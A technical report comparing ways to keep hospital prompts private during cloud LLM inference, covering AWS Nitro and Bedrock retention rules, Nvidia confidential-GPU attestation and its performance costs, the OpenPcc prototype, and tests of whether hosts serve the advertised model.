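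The measurements describe how the machine started, so they don't capture changes made while it is running that disappear on restart. The image has to prevent those. The KMS rule also checks only the values it lists. According to Miggo, a security firm, a flaw in AWS's measurement tool left one of the relevant values out of its results until version 1.1.0. A customer who copied those results into a rule would have left that value unchecked.

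The attestation also still depends on Amazon. The Nitro Hypervisor signs the document, and AWS's *Validate a NitroTPM Attestation Document* places the root of trust, the component that everything else relies on, within the Nitro System. Two of the document's values cover early boot code that AWS controls. AWS's *NitroTPM Attestation Document contents* explains that these values never change, so that AWS can update the code safely. Customers therefore cannot use them to detect changes to that code.

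EC2 attestation is still useful because the hospital chooses the serving software and so doesn't have to take Amazon's word for what it does with prompts. The hospital can also show an outside party, such as a regulator, that its own administrators cannot read the records, although a party that doesn't use KMS must build its own system for checking the attestation documents. The hospital must still trust the Nitro System, as Mantle's customers must. Encrypting the GPU's own memory is a separate feature of Nvidia's chips.

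### What outsiders have examined

The main outside evidence about Nitro is a review by NCC Group, a British security consultancy. AWS commissioned it in late 2022 (Redford, 2023, *Public Report*). The reviewers judged that the architecture fully supported all seven claims they considered, including that no employee can log in to a Nitro server, that no administrative command can reach customer content, and that servers run only tested and signed software.

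NCC Group reviewed only Nitro's design. According to *Affirmations sur les API et la sécurité d'AWS Nitro System* (Redford and Kuan, 2023), the French edition of the report, the team interviewed Nitro's engineers and read documents that AWS supplied, but ran no hands-on tests. The hypervisor, the Nitro Cards and their software, and physical security were out of scope. NCC Group could not vouch for the accuracy of what AWS told it or confirm that the real system matched the design. It also gave no assurance about later policy changes, whether AWS chose them or was forced into them.

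The review is good evidence that experienced security engineers found no flaw in the design, but it is weak evidence about any particular server in 2026. It also predates Mantle by more than two years, so it covers the system Mantle is built on but none of Mantle's own software.

AWS has since tried to prove that one part of the foundation, the Nitro Isolation Engine, works. The engine is a small program that runs beneath the rest of the hypervisor and controls all access to virtual machines' memory, including the hypervisor's. InfoQ (2026) reported that it became generally available in June 2026, along with instances built on Graviton5, Amazon's newest general-purpose processor.

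Engineers established the program's properties by formal verification, which uses mathematical proof to cover every possible sequence of events, where testing covers only the cases someone tries. Chong, Dockins and colleagues describe about 330,000 lines of models and proofs, which a computer checked. The confidentiality proof works roughly as follows. Take two possible states of the server, *s* and *s′*, that differ only in the private data of one virtual machine. An observer outside that machine can't tell them apart, written *s* ≈ *s′*. Let *f* be any operation that the proof covers. The engineers proved that

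*s* ≈ *s′* implies *f*(*s*) ≈ *f*(*s′*).

The observer still can't tell the two states apart after any number of such operations, so what the observer sees cannot depend on the private data. The proof excludes information that a virtual machine is permitted to disclose. A separate proof shows that operations on one virtual machine leave another's private data unchanged.

This is much stronger than a review of documents, but it covers less. Saidi notes in *AWS Nitro Isolation Engine* that the proofs assume that the hardware and the compiler, which turns source code into a runnable program, are correct. According to Chong and colleagues, the proofs so far mainly cover the operations that create, run and shut down virtual machines. The proofs do not yet cover the management of PCI devices, and GPUs usually connect to the rest of a server through PCI.

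AWS has announced the Isolation Engine only for Graviton5 instances, not for its large AI machines, such as the new ones with Nvidia's Vera Rubin GPUs that PCQuest's *AWS re:Invent 2026* describes. It also hasn't said which machines run Mantle. Bedrock customers therefore have no public basis for assuming that the proofs cover the server that processes their prompts. Saidi wrote that AWS planned to let third parties inspect the source code and proofs. They could then check the mathematics without relying on Amazon, but they would still need evidence that the servers run the same code.

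### Two endpoints, different logs

Bedrock customers can send requests to two endpoints, an older one with `bedrock-runtime` in its address and a newer one with `bedrock-mantle`. Both use the Mantle engine, although only the newer one is named after it, and AWS's *Endpoints supported by Amazon Bedrock* confirms that the zero-operator-access design applies to every Bedrock model. AWS recommends the older endpoint for most new applications.

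The two endpoints differ in what customers can see of their own activity. According to AWS, CloudTrail, its record of calls to AWS services, classes model requests as management events on the older endpoint and as data events on the newer one. CloudTrail records management events by default, but customers have to turn on recording for data events. A hospital that moves to the newer endpoint could therefore unknowingly lose its record of which employees called which model. On either endpoint, CloudTrail would not show whether anyone at Amazon had looked at a prompt.

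### What AWS keeps, and for which models

Even when staff cannot access the machines, the software can still save prompts, and separate rules determine who can read the saved copies. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* makes zero operator access "subject to" abuse checks. On any model, AWS may store, review and report to the authorities an image that appears to show child sexual abuse. The other rules depend on the model.

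| Models on Bedrock | What AWS keeps to detect abuse | Who examines it |
|---|---|---|
| Open-weight models, including OpenAI's gpt-oss | Nothing specific to the model | – |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Nothing specific to the model | – |
| OpenAI's closed models | Requests and answers that an automatic classifier flags, for up to 30 days | Automated systems |
| Claude Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2 | All requests and answers, for up to 30 days | Automated systems and, in some cases, AWS staff |

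AWS's guides are inconsistent about human review of Claude Fable requests. The abuse-detection guide limits it to traffic that a classifier has flagged, while the retention guide allows AWS to review any request. Under the retention guide, AWS staff would be entitled to read every prompt a hospital sends, including those that raised no suspicion.

AWS can also save conversations with models that don't require retention. Bedrock's Responses API stores conversations by default so that an application can return to them, unless the customer chooses zero retention or turns storage off in the request. AWS advises anyone who needs guaranteed zero retention to set the mode to `none`, which makes Bedrock refuse requests to any model that requires retention. The setting applies to one region at a time, so a hospital that uses Bedrock in several regions must set it in each.

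The terms for Claude Fable have already changed once. When AWS launched Fable 5 in June 2026, customers had to agree to share their prompts and answers with Anthropic for 30 days. AWS warned that the data would leave its "data and security boundary". In the Mantle post six months earlier, AWS had assured customers that developers had no mechanism for reaching their data. Chris Farris of the research firm Securosis objected that anyone with the right key could switch on sharing for a whole account with a single command. Farris also found that Anthropic's support page contradicted AWS by saying the retained data was inside the customer's AWS environment.

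Some regulated customers found the change unacceptable. InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026) quoted a German user who called it a "deal breaker" and another who said they could not legally share health data with Anthropic without a separate agreement. AWS withdrew the model three days after launch because of an unrelated US export-control directive. By September, when Fable 5.1 arrived, AWS had moved the review inside its own boundary. It now says the sharing setting is a leftover and sends nothing to developers.

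The episode showed that a zero-operator-access design only partly constrains the company that runs it. Sharing prompts with Anthropic would have required only software and terms that Amazon had approved, without anyone logging in to a Mantle machine. A customer can partly protect itself with an organisation-wide rule that blocks every retention mode except `none`, but it relies on Amazon to enforce that rule.

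Anthropic says in *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* that it wants the data because serious misuse can be spread over many sessions and accounts, so nobody can detect it by checking each request and then deleting the request. As a compromise, it proposes keeping the records in the customer's own cloud storage, under the customer's encryption keys, where automated systems would search them for misuse and send any warnings to the customer's staff. Until that is ready, eligible customers can use Fable 5 and 5.1 on Bedrock with zero retention, but only until 31 December 2026. A hospital that uses K3 or Opus 4.8 doesn't need this exemption.

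## Running a model on Nvidia's confidential GPUs

A hospital that checks its own machine on Amazon's EC2 must still trust Amazon's hypervisor. Nvidia's confidential GPUs are meant to make that trust unnecessary. The cloud company still owns the server and can switch it off, but it shouldn't be able to read the data the server is processing. The hospital then has to trust Nvidia, which made the GPU, and Intel or AMD, which made the processor beside it.

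### How a GPU joins a trusted execution environment

Nvidia publishes overviews of its confidential mode but few specifications, and most of the firmware is closed. The fullest outside account is *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at IBM Research and Ohio State University. They reconstructed the system on an H100, the first Nvidia GPU to offer the mode. They modified Nvidia's open-source driver to record its traffic with the chip, then compared the records with Nvidia's patents. Some of what follows is therefore their inference.

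A GPU cannot set up a TEE alone, so the processor must first create a confidential virtual machine. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) lists the suitable processors: Intel's with Trust Domain Extensions (TDX), and AMD's with Secure Encrypted Virtualization (SEV), preferably SEV-SNP, which also resists tampering with memory. The processor gives the virtual machine its own encryption key and encrypts whatever the machine writes to memory. The host then assigns the GPU to that machine. The prompts and the serving software are in the virtual machine before anything reaches the GPU, so an attacker who breaks into the virtual machine doesn't need to attack the GPU.

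**Measured boot.** When the GPU starts, a small security processor on the chip checks Nvidia's signature on the firmware before running it. Each GPU has a secret key that Nvidia fused into the silicon at the factory. The chip mixes this secret with measurements of its firmware to produce the key it later uses to sign attestation reports.

The GPU and the driver, which runs inside the virtual machine, then set up a session by agreeing on a shared secret through an industry protocol called SPDM. From this secret they derive separate keys for different kinds of traffic, 44 in all on an H100. The host carries the messages between them but has none of the keys.

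Most of the GPU's memory becomes a Compute Protected Region, which a hardware firewall blocks the host from accessing. The firewall also hides most of the GPU's control registers, the settings that an administrator could ordinarily read and change. Gu and colleagues tested this by reading every position in the H100's main register space, about 4.2 million of them. They found that 7.94 per cent returned data with confidential mode off, and 0.02 per cent (1,042 positions) with it on. Nvidia hasn't documented what those 1,042 positions do, and the researchers asked it to.

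An H100 holds prompts and weights unencrypted inside the protected region and relies on the firewall to keep others out. Sources disagree about whether Blackwell, the next generation, encrypts its memory. *Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek, Copik and colleagues, 2025), a study from ETH Zurich, says it does. *The Serialized Bridge* (Yin and Wang, 2026) says Blackwell only firewalls the memory, and points to matrix multiplication on a Blackwell B300 running at 99.8 per cent of normal speed. That evidence is indirect, and the paper relies partly on Gu and colleagues' analysis of the older chip. The difference matters mostly against someone who can physically probe the memory, an attack that the design's threat model excludes anyway.

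The processor doesn't let the GPU read the virtual machine's private memory, so the driver encrypts each prompt and places it in a staging buffer, an area of ordinary memory that the host can see. The GPU copies the encrypted prompt and decrypts it inside the protected region. Answers come back the same way. A counter changes with every message, so the host cannot pass off an old message as a new one.

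Gu and colleagues looked for leaks along six such paths. The driver's commands to the GPU's control processor were encrypted, but their headers were not, so a host could follow the driver's activity and might reorder or drop commands. The duration of some transfers also hinted at their size. These leaks reveal something about the workload but not the words of a prompt. The researchers could not determine whether CUDA, the Nvidia software that moves prompts and weights, leaks data, because its code is closed. They saw it fetch encryption keys, and they expect that it uses them on all user data. They reported their findings to Nvidia.

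Combined attestation gives the customer evidence about both the processor and the GPU before they send anything private. The processor signs a measurement of the virtual machine, and the GPU signs a report with up to 64 measurements of its firmware and settings. A verifier checks that the GPU's certificates lead back to Nvidia and that Nvidia has not revoked them, then compares the measurements with reference values that Nvidia publishes. If everything matches, the virtual machine can mark the GPU as ready for work. The customer needs both reports because a host could connect a genuine GPU to a virtual machine altered to copy every prompt, and the GPU's report would still pass verification.

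Nvidia also runs a service that checks the two reports together, according to NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down*. The service is convenient, but it means Nvidia makes the chip, writes the closed firmware, supplies the reference values and checks the reports.

**Releasing the keys.** Once the reports pass verification, whoever owns a secret, such as the key to a hospital's encrypted records, can send it to the virtual machine. Red Hat's *Enhancing AI inference security with confidential computing* (2025) describes the same step for closed weights, which the developer sends to the host encrypted and the virtual machine decrypts only inside the TEE.

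Biderman, Narayan and Ré's *Mind the Trust Gap* describes a chat application, built at Stanford, in which the user's computer checks the processor and the GPU of a rented Azure machine before sending the first message. This adds two to six seconds to the start of each chat. Users still had to trust Microsoft, because Azure's virtual machine contained closed-source code. A hospital renting such a machine should therefore ask which parts of the measured software it can read or replace, as well as whether the GPU is confidential.

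### From the H100 to Blackwell

Confidential mode on the H100 first covered a single GPU per virtual machine, a serious limit for large models, which have to be split over several GPUs that exchange intermediate results through NVLink, Nvidia's fast interconnect. For the H100 and H200, Nvidia then introduced Protected PCIe, a mode that assigns eight GPUs and the four switches connecting them to one confidential virtual machine. Nvidia says attestation in this mode covers the switches too. The PCIe traffic between processor and GPUs stays encrypted, but the traffic between GPUs does not, because encryption would have slowed it too much on that generation. The customer therefore has to assume that nobody taps the links inside the server.

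Blackwell's server GPUs, the B200 and B300, have hardware that encrypts NVLink traffic, and up to eight of them can work together in one confidential virtual machine. A host can also divide the eight among several virtual machines. Yin and Wang, who work for the confidential-computing company Phala, found that their B300 server allowed groups of one, two, four or eight GPUs. When two customers' virtual machines ran at the same time with two GPUs each, each machine saw only its own pair. On the older generation, a customer who wanted more than one confidential GPU had to take the whole server.

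Sharing makes customers depend on the host in a new way, because the cloud company runs Fabric Manager, the software that sets up the switches and decides where NVLink traffic can go. Customers can check the GPUs and the virtual machine, but Yin and Wang point out that attestation doesn't yet cover Fabric Manager or the routing tables it writes. They suggest moving Fabric Manager into its own virtual machine, which customers could attest.

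Blackwell GPUs still use staging buffers. A newer standard, TDISP, would let a verified GPU read the virtual machine's private memory directly, with encryption built into the PCIe connection, but both the processor and the GPU have to support it. Gu and colleagues note that Nvidia's version 590 driver still used staging buffers for both GPU generations, and that the first Linux support for encrypting the connection arrived only in February 2026. Most of the slowdown on a single GPU comes from passing everything through the encrypted staging buffers.

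### What the protection costs

All the benchmarks compare a machine in confidential mode with one in normal mode. The loss in throughput (tokens produced per second) ranges from nothing measurable to well over a third, depending mainly on the serving software, the size of the model and the workload the researchers ran.

Chrapek and colleagues rented H100s from Azure with and without confidential computing and ran Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters on them, varying the number of requests processed together (the batch) and the length of the input. Throughput was 4.4 to 7.5 per cent lower on the confidential machine, and the loss was smaller with larger batches and longer inputs. These were separate machines, so small differences between them could have affected the result.

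*Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (Wang, Waqas and Smith, 2026), a study by engineers at Mozilla's advertising subsidiary Anonym, found larger losses. The engineers tested Mistral-7B and Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B on one H100 on Google Cloud. In the first test, requests arrived at a constant rate of ten per second for Mistral and five per second for Qwen3.

| Constant request rate | Mistral-7B | Qwen3-30B-A3B |
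|---|---|---|
| Normal throughput, tokens per second | 1,459 | 994 |
| Confidential throughput, tokens per second | 1,239 | 820 |
| Loss against the normal machine | 15.0% | 17.5% |
| Extra wait for the first token | 21.8% | 27.8% |

The paper divides the throughput gaps by the slower, confidential figure, which gives 17.7 and 21.1 per cent. A firm can use these percentages to plan how much more confidential capacity it would need to match the normal machine.

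The second test kept a fixed number of requests in progress by starting a new one whenever one finished. Throughput was 10 to 17 per cent lower on the confidential machine than on the normal one. The larger model also reached its limit sooner on the confidential machine, at 0.84 requests per second with 32 in progress, while on the normal machine it levelled off at 1.01 with 40. At 32 requests, a typical user waited 20.8 seconds for the first token on the confidential machine, against 2.9 seconds on the normal one. A company that tested its service only under light load could miss this delay. Wang and colleagues did not trace the causes, and they had switched off Secure Boot, so the machine they measured was not fully secured.

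Biderman and colleagues found that model size made an even larger difference on an H100. Averaged over several batch sizes, confidential mode reduced throughput by 22 per cent for a model with 3 billion parameters and by 0.3 per cent for one with 32 billion. A bigger model spends more time on arithmetic, which confidential mode hardly slows.

The most detailed Blackwell study comes from Confidential.ai, a company in the field. In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026) ran each comparison on the same GPUs and disks in one server with eight B200s, changing only the confidential settings. With well-tuned software, the performance loss was about 1 to 3 per cent. For MiniMax-M2.7, a Chinese mixture-of-experts model with 229 billion parameters, it was 1.5 per cent on four GPUs and about 3 per cent on eight, based on medians of five runs.

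Performance was far worse with the released version of SGLang, a popular program for serving models. The small Qwen3-8B lost 34 to 39 per cent on a single GPU. The company's best single-GPU result, a loss of under 1 per cent, came from a patched SGLang serving a much larger model, Qwen2.5-72B, so the two figures do not isolate the effect of the patches. Their effect is clearer in the time per token on a single confidential GPU, which they cut from 8.68 to 5.63 milliseconds, matching the GPU's speed in normal mode.

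Yin and Wang's results fall between the two. A busy B300 running vLLM, another widely used serving program, lost 13 to 27 per cent of its throughput, depending on the model. At about 1.2 requests per second, it lost only 1.1 per cent, because it was idle much of the time. Yin and Wang ran most of the B300 tests only once before returning the borrowed hardware, so the large effects are more reliable than the exact figures.

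Nvidia tested Qwen3.5-397B on a B300 server, using software that already included some of the fixes. It advertises up to 98 per cent of normal performance, but the loss is 2 per cent or less in only two of the 14 settings in its table. Losses range from 1.0 to 7.5 per cent and average about 4. Nvidia, Phala and Confidential.ai all have a commercial interest in reporting small losses, but Phala and Confidential.ai also published the large losses that a customer with ordinary software would see.

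### The two parts of the cost

Asad and Grunseid trace the loss to a fixed charge each time the processor gives the GPU something to do, and a charge on the data that GPUs send one another. Suppose that producing the next token for every request in a batch, which is one step, normally takes *t* milliseconds. Let *k* be the number of operations the processor starts in each step and *c* the extra time that each one takes in confidential mode. Let *s* be the part of the step spent waiting for traffic between GPUs, and *e* the fraction by which encryption lengthens that wait. The protected step then takes

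*t′* = *t* + *kc* + *es*,

and the machine loses the fraction 1 − *t*/*t′* of its throughput.

A GPU runs a model as a series of small programs, called kernels, that the CPU launches one after another. In confidential mode, each launch goes through the encrypted control channel. Asad and Grunseid timed a launch on a B200 at 3.45 microseconds normally and 15.7 in confidential mode, so the added time per launch, *c*, is about 12 microseconds. On a server with all eight GPUs in one confidential group, *c* was about 31 microseconds.

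They then checked this per-launch delay against a real model. When vLLM ran Qwen3.5-9B on eight requests at once, it made about 185 launches per step, which at 12 microseconds each predicts 2.2 milliseconds of extra time. The measured step time grew by 2.28 milliseconds, from 4.51 to 6.79. Throughput fell by a third, although the GPU's arithmetic was hardly any slower.

Batching helps because the GPU handles all the requests in a batch with the same launches. The numbers in the next table are illustrative and assume a single GPU, 185 launches at 12 microseconds each, and a normal step of 4 milliseconds plus 0.1 milliseconds per request.

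| Requests in the batch | Normal step | Protected step | Extra time per token | Throughput lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 4.8 ms | 7.0 ms | 0.28 ms | 31% |
| 64 | 10.4 ms | 12.6 ms | 0.03 ms | 17% |
| 256 | 29.6 ms | 31.8 ms | 0.01 ms | 7% |

Every row includes the same extra 2.2 milliseconds, but in the last row 256 requests share it. This favours a cloud company with many customers over a hospital that serves a few nurses on its own rented GPU.

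Better software can reduce *k*. Nvidia's CUDA graphs record a series of launches so that the processor can start them all with one command. With five launches instead of 185, the smallest batch in the table would lose about 1 per cent. In Asad and Grunseid's synthetic test, recording the whole step reduced the slowdown from 2.41 times to 1.04 times.

Copying data back from the GPU causes a related loss, which larger batches don't remove. Serving software normally starts the next step while the last step's tokens are still being copied to the processor. In confidential mode the copy blocks the program that requested it, so the GPU sits idle until the copy finishes. That is why stock SGLang lost 34 per cent with 16 requests in progress and 39 per cent with 64. It may also explain why Biderman and colleagues saw the overhead rise at batches of 32 and more, against the trend in the table, though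 they did not investigate the cause.

The fix is to have a separate thread wait for the copy, or to stop overlapping the work. In one of Yin and Wang's tests, turning overlapping off with a single vLLM setting raised confidential throughput from 3,550 to 4,104 tokens per second, compared with 4,522 on the normal machine. The same setting slows a normal GPU, so a standard configuration will be wrong for a confidential machine.

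The model also goes through the encrypted route when it loads. On both of Yin and Wang's Blackwell machines, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b took 287 seconds to load with vLLM's default method and under 9 seconds with a loader designed for confidential mode. The load time matters to a host that starts machines on demand, but it doesn't slow a model that stays loaded.

Encryption reduced the bandwidth between B200s by about 11 to 18 per cent in Asad and Grunseid's direct transfer tests, and small messages took roughly four times as long. Larger batches don't reduce the relative slowdown, because they send more data. For example, if a step takes 10 milliseconds and the GPUs spend 2 of them waiting for one another's results, encryption that makes the wait a tenth longer extends the step to 10.2 milliseconds, a slowdown of about 2 per cent. Doubling the batch might double the step to 20 milliseconds and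 the wait to 4, and the slowdown would still be about 2 per cent.

How much data the GPUs need to send depends on how the host divides the model. In tensor parallelism, each GPU holds a slice of every layer, and the GPUs combine their partial results after each layer. The host can instead keep a request's attention calculations, which relate its tokens to one another, on a single GPU and spread only the experts across several. When Asad and Grunseid split the attention of MiniMax-M2.7 between two GPUs, the loss grew from 9.0 per cent with inputs of 4,000 tokens to 14.5 per cent with 32,000. For Qwen3.5-397B, with its attention unsplit, the loss fell from 11.1 to 1.9 per cent. They used short answers and turned off some optimisations, so the direction of each trend is more informative than the size of the losses.

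The slowdown also depends on the workload, because GPUs exchange most of their data while reading the prompt and much less while writing each token of the answer. On eight GPUs, confidential mode reduced MiniMax-M2.7's throughput by 14.4 per cent when it wrote 256 tokens per request, and by about 1 per cent when it wrote 2,048. By this measure, a hospital assistant that reads a long record and answers yes or no would lose much more throughput than one that drafts discharge letters.

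### Fitting Kimi K3 into protected memory

A model that fits on one GPU avoids the second charge altogether, but the largest open models do not come close. The number of GPUs needed for the weights alone is the size of the weights divided by the usable memory of each GPU, rounded up. At 4 bits, or half a byte, per weight, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters takes up

2.8 × 10¹² × 0.5 bytes = 1.4 terabytes.

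Asad and Grunseid measured 183 gigabytes of usable memory on a B200, so the 1,400 gigabytes of weights need eight of them (1,400 ÷ 183 = 7.7). A B300 has 288 gigabytes, so five would hold the weights (1,400 ÷ 288 = 4.9). A host that assigns confidential B300s only in groups of one, two, four or eight would still have to assign all eight.

Kimi K3's published files are slightly larger, at 1.56 terabytes. They need nine B200s, one more than a confidential group can contain. They would fit on six B300s, and a full server of eight would have about 700 gigabytes left for the text the model is working on. At 16 bits per weight, the model would need twenty B300s.

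Serving K3 therefore requires traffic between GPUs, and on B200s it also requires traffic between servers. Confidential mode currently prevents network cards from reading GPU memory directly, as they usually would, so data sent between servers has to pass through the CPUs and their staging buffers. Chrapek and colleagues cite a limit of 3 gigabytes per second between confidential H100 machines, compared with 40 between normal ones. Yin and Wang measured 510 gigabytes per second between two B300s inside one confidential virtual machine. A host that wants to offer K3 confidentially at a reasonable speed would do best to keep it within one server.

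The largest model in these studies, Qwen3.5-397B, has about a seventh of K3's parameters, so the percentage losses they report are only a rough guide to K3's. Nvidia's next generation may make K3 easier to fit. According to NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions*, Vera Rubin NVL72 extends the protected area across a rack of 72 GPUs and 36 processors. Nvidia claims that it runs at nearly unencrypted speed, but this still needs to be tested as it was on Blackwell.

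### Where to rent a confidential GPU

Two of the large clouds rent Nvidia GPUs in confidential mode. The machines researchers have tested there each have a single H100. AWS protects its GPU machines with its own Nitro System instead.

| Cloud | GPU | Processor | Ordinary memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Azure (NCCads_H100_v5) | One H100, 94 GB | AMD, 40 virtual cores | 320 GB |
| Google Cloud (a3-highgpu-1g) | One H100, 80 GB | Intel with TDX, 26 virtual cores | 234 GB |

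Chrapek and colleagues found in September 2025 that only these two clouds offered confidential H100s for production use and that no cloud offered Blackwell in confidential mode. In 2026, Wang and colleagues still say that Google requires the one-GPU machine type for a confidential H100. Cloud catalogues change quickly, so customers should check whether Blackwell machines have been added. The Blackwell results show what the hardware can do, but they don't show that every cloud sells it. Phala's servers, for example, were on loan from the manufacturer Supermicro.

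At 4 bits per weight, 80 gigabytes can hold at most 160 billion parameters, which leaves no memory for the text being processed. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b takes up about 63 gigabytes and fits on either machine. K3 would need twenty of Google's H100s, joined by slow connections between virtual machines. A hospital can therefore rent a confidential GPU to run a mid-sized open model, but to run K3 with the same protection, it has to find a host with a confidential eight-GPU B300 server or buy one.

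A small model may not need a GPU. Chrapek and colleagues also ran Llama 2 on Intel processors inside a TEE, and throughput on a single processor was usually less than 10 per cent lower than without the TEE. A confidential H100 cost up to twice as much per token as the Intel processors at small batch sizes, and about the same at a batch size of 128. A confidential virtual machine without a GPU could therefore be cheaper for a clinic that sends a few short notes an hour to a 7-billion-parameter model.

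## OpenPcc and proving which model answered

A hospital that uses Bedrock gets a managed service but cannot check the machines. If it rents its own confidential GPU, it can check the machine but has to run the model itself. Some services combine the two approaches, so the host runs the model while the user's software examines the evidence and decides whether to send the prompt. *OpenPcc* (2026) describes an open-source research prototype of this kind. It serves the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, Meta's open-weight model, on an Intel processor with TDX and one Nvidia H100, both of which any host can buy.

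OpenPCC, with three capitals at the end, is a different project, a framework from the start-up Confident Security. Former Apple and Databricks engineers launched it in November 2025, according to Axios' *New open-source wrapper keeps AI data private* (2025). Both names allude to Apple's Private Cloud Compute (PCC), which handles requests too demanding for Apple's own devices. *Bilateral Protection for Private LoRA Inference with Intel TDX* (2026) mixes up the two names, using the start-up's spelling for the Llama prototype.

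### Keeping the operator out

OpenPcc assumes that a dishonest cloud company or service administrator may control the operating system, the hypervisor, the network and the physical servers, and that the two may work together to read or record prompts. It does not cover side channels (indirect clues such as timing), denial of service, or attacks on the model itself, such as prompt injection. The hospital's assistant could therefore still reveal a patient's name if it fetches a malicious web page.

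The paper also argues that whoever runs a service should not be the one who vouches for it. Apple did both when it ran PCC only on its own chips. In OpenPcc, Intel and Nvidia vouch for the hardware, and someone else hosts the service.

The system has three parts: the client on the user's computer, a gateway that passes messages along, and an inference node, which is a confidential virtual machine with a GPU. A request goes through four stages.

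1. **Before the session.** The node makes a pair of keys when it starts and keeps the private one inside its protected memory. The client makes its own pair.
2. **Validation.** The client asks the gateway for an attestation token. If the gateway doesn't have a current one, the node collects evidence from its processor and GPU and sends it to Intel Trust Authority, Intel's checking service, which returns one signed token covering both. The gateway gives the client this token and the node's public key.
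3. **Inference.** If the token passes the client's checks, the client derives an encryption key from its own private key and the node's public key, and encrypts the prompt. The node can derive the same key, but the gateway can't, so it forwards a message it cannot read. The node decrypts the prompt, runs the model and encrypts the answer.
4. **Wiping.** Before the answer leaves, the node erases the decrypted prompt and the intermediate results that the model stored while reading it, from which an attacker could reconstruct the prompt.

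The last stage rules out prompt caching, which Bedrock offers for Kimi K3, because caching depends on keeping those results. A host that wipes them every time has to process a long shared document again for each question.

### What the client checks

Before sending anything, the client verifies the token's signature using Intel's published keys and checks the token's contents against a policy. Among other things, the policy requires a genuine H100 with secure boot on and debugging off, and GPU measurements that match the reference values.

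The third check ties the token to the node's public key, *k*, as the signature did in the clinic's exchange. The node submits *k* with its evidence, and Intel's service joins it to a random number, *n*, and puts the hash of the two in the signed token:

*h* = SHA-512(*n* ‖ *k*).

The client computes the same hash from the key it received and stops if the two differ.

The prototype's policy is looser than the design. It accepts a processor whose security status is "OutOfDate", meaning it lacks recent fixes. The security analysis relies on measurements of the firmware, the kernel and the application, but of these, the implementation's list of checks includes only the firmware. A client that made only the listed checks would not notice if the serving program copied prompts.

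The paper's comparison table lists OpenPcc as having reproducible builds and user anonymity, but the closing pages leave both to future work. Nobody can yet rebuild the machine image and get the same measurement, and the gateway still sees each user's internet address. The token also covers only one processor and one GPU, and the paper leaves models spread over several GPUs, including K3, for later.

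### Caching and cost

Collecting and checking the evidence takes about two seconds, far too long to repeat for every question. The gateway therefore keeps each token for up to five minutes, the lifetime that Intel's service gives it. If *N* requests share a token, the attestation cost per request in milliseconds is

2,032 / *N* + 1.53,

where 1.53 is the time the client's own checks take. A single user who constantly requests 128-token answers at the measured 88 tokens per second gets through about 206 in five minutes, which brings the cost to about 11 milliseconds each. With 1,000 requests it falls to 3.6.

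In the clinic's exchange, the client knew the evidence was new because it had chosen the random number itself. Here Intel's service chooses the number, and the evidence may be five minutes old. This matters little, because the measurements describe how the machine started and would be the same in a new token. The greater risk is that the node keeps the same key until it restarts. Someone who recorded the encrypted traffic and later extracted that key could decrypt everything clients had sent since the node started.

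The researchers measured the overhead by comparing OpenPcc with the same server and gateway running without confidential computing, in 16 combinations of prompt length and batch size. The median wait for the first token was 6.7 per cent longer, and the model then generated text 3.8 per cent more slowly. The paper concludes that the added wait is a single-digit percentage in every case, but in its own results the wait grew by less than 10 per cent in only 11 of the 16 combinations, and by 28.9 per cent for a single 32-token prompt. The client, gateway and node ran on one physical machine, so the figures exclude real network delays.

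Turning the model into a networked service slowed it far more than protecting it did. With 64 prompts of 1,024 tokens each, every user received 63 tokens per second when vLLM ran directly on the node, but 26 through the server and gateway, even without confidential computing.

### One name, different models

OpenPcc's client does not check the weights. The hardware measures what is present when the machine starts, and the weights are loaded from disk afterwards, so the token could look the same if the node loaded a quantised copy of Llama or another model altogether. A hospital would know that its prompts were private, but not which model had processed them.

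Customers have reason to ask which model answered. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) tested 31 commercial endpoints (addresses that accept requests for a model) for four Llama models in the summer of 2024. Eleven gave answers that differed measurably from those of Meta's published weights.

Their test collects several answers to the same prompts from the host and from a trusted copy of the model. Let *p* and *p′* be two answers from the trusted copy, *q* and *q′* two from the host, and *k*(*a*, *b*) the number of positions at which two answers have the same token. The distance between the host and the trusted copy is

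*D* = average *k*(*p*, *p′*) + average *k*(*q*, *q′*) − 2 × average *k*(*p*, *q*).

If both sources run the same model, all three averages are about equal and *D* is about zero. If two answers from the same source agree at 10 positions on average, but an answer from each source agrees at only 7, then *D* = 10 + 10 − (2 × 7) = 6, and the test checks whether chance could explain a gap that large. Each audit cost less than a dollar. An audit can show that the sources differ but not why, and the hosts may well have changed since 2024.

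Quantisation is one cause. *compar:IA* (2026), the French government's site for comparing models, warns that some hosts may serve versions at 8 bits or lower without saying so. Some hosts do disclose it. *KBF* (2026), a study of a fingerprinting test, sent questions to the Chinese model GLM-4.7 on five hosts that served it at either 8 or 4 bits.

Mistakes in the serving software are another cause, and Moonshot has studied them closely because users may blame Kimi for a host's errors. After releasing Kimi K2 Thinking, it investigated complaints about odd benchmark scores and traced many to wrong settings, such as the temperature, which controls how randomly the model picks each token. Kimi's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* then reported "widespread" differences between Moonshot's own service and outside hosts.

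In April 2026 Moonshot released its current tests for outside hosts, the Kimi Vendor Verifier, alongside K2.6. The tests first check that a host enforces the right settings, then cover images, tool calls, coding and a long mathematics exam. Moonshot chose the exam because long answers can reveal quantisation damage that short tests miss. A full run took about 15 hours on two eight-GPU servers. Moonshot published its own scores, including 98.4 on the mathematics exam, but none for named hosts, so outsiders cannot judge how large the differences are. Moonshot also sells access to Kimi, so it competes with the hosts it tests.

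*Chasing 100% Accuracy*, an engineer's account on the vLLM project's site, gives a clearer example. Moonshot's earlier test sent 4,000 requests to its own service, which made 1,286 tool calls with no formatting errors. When the engineer loaded Moonshot's published K2 weights into vLLM, they got results they called "broken". The weights were correct, but the software served them incorrectly.

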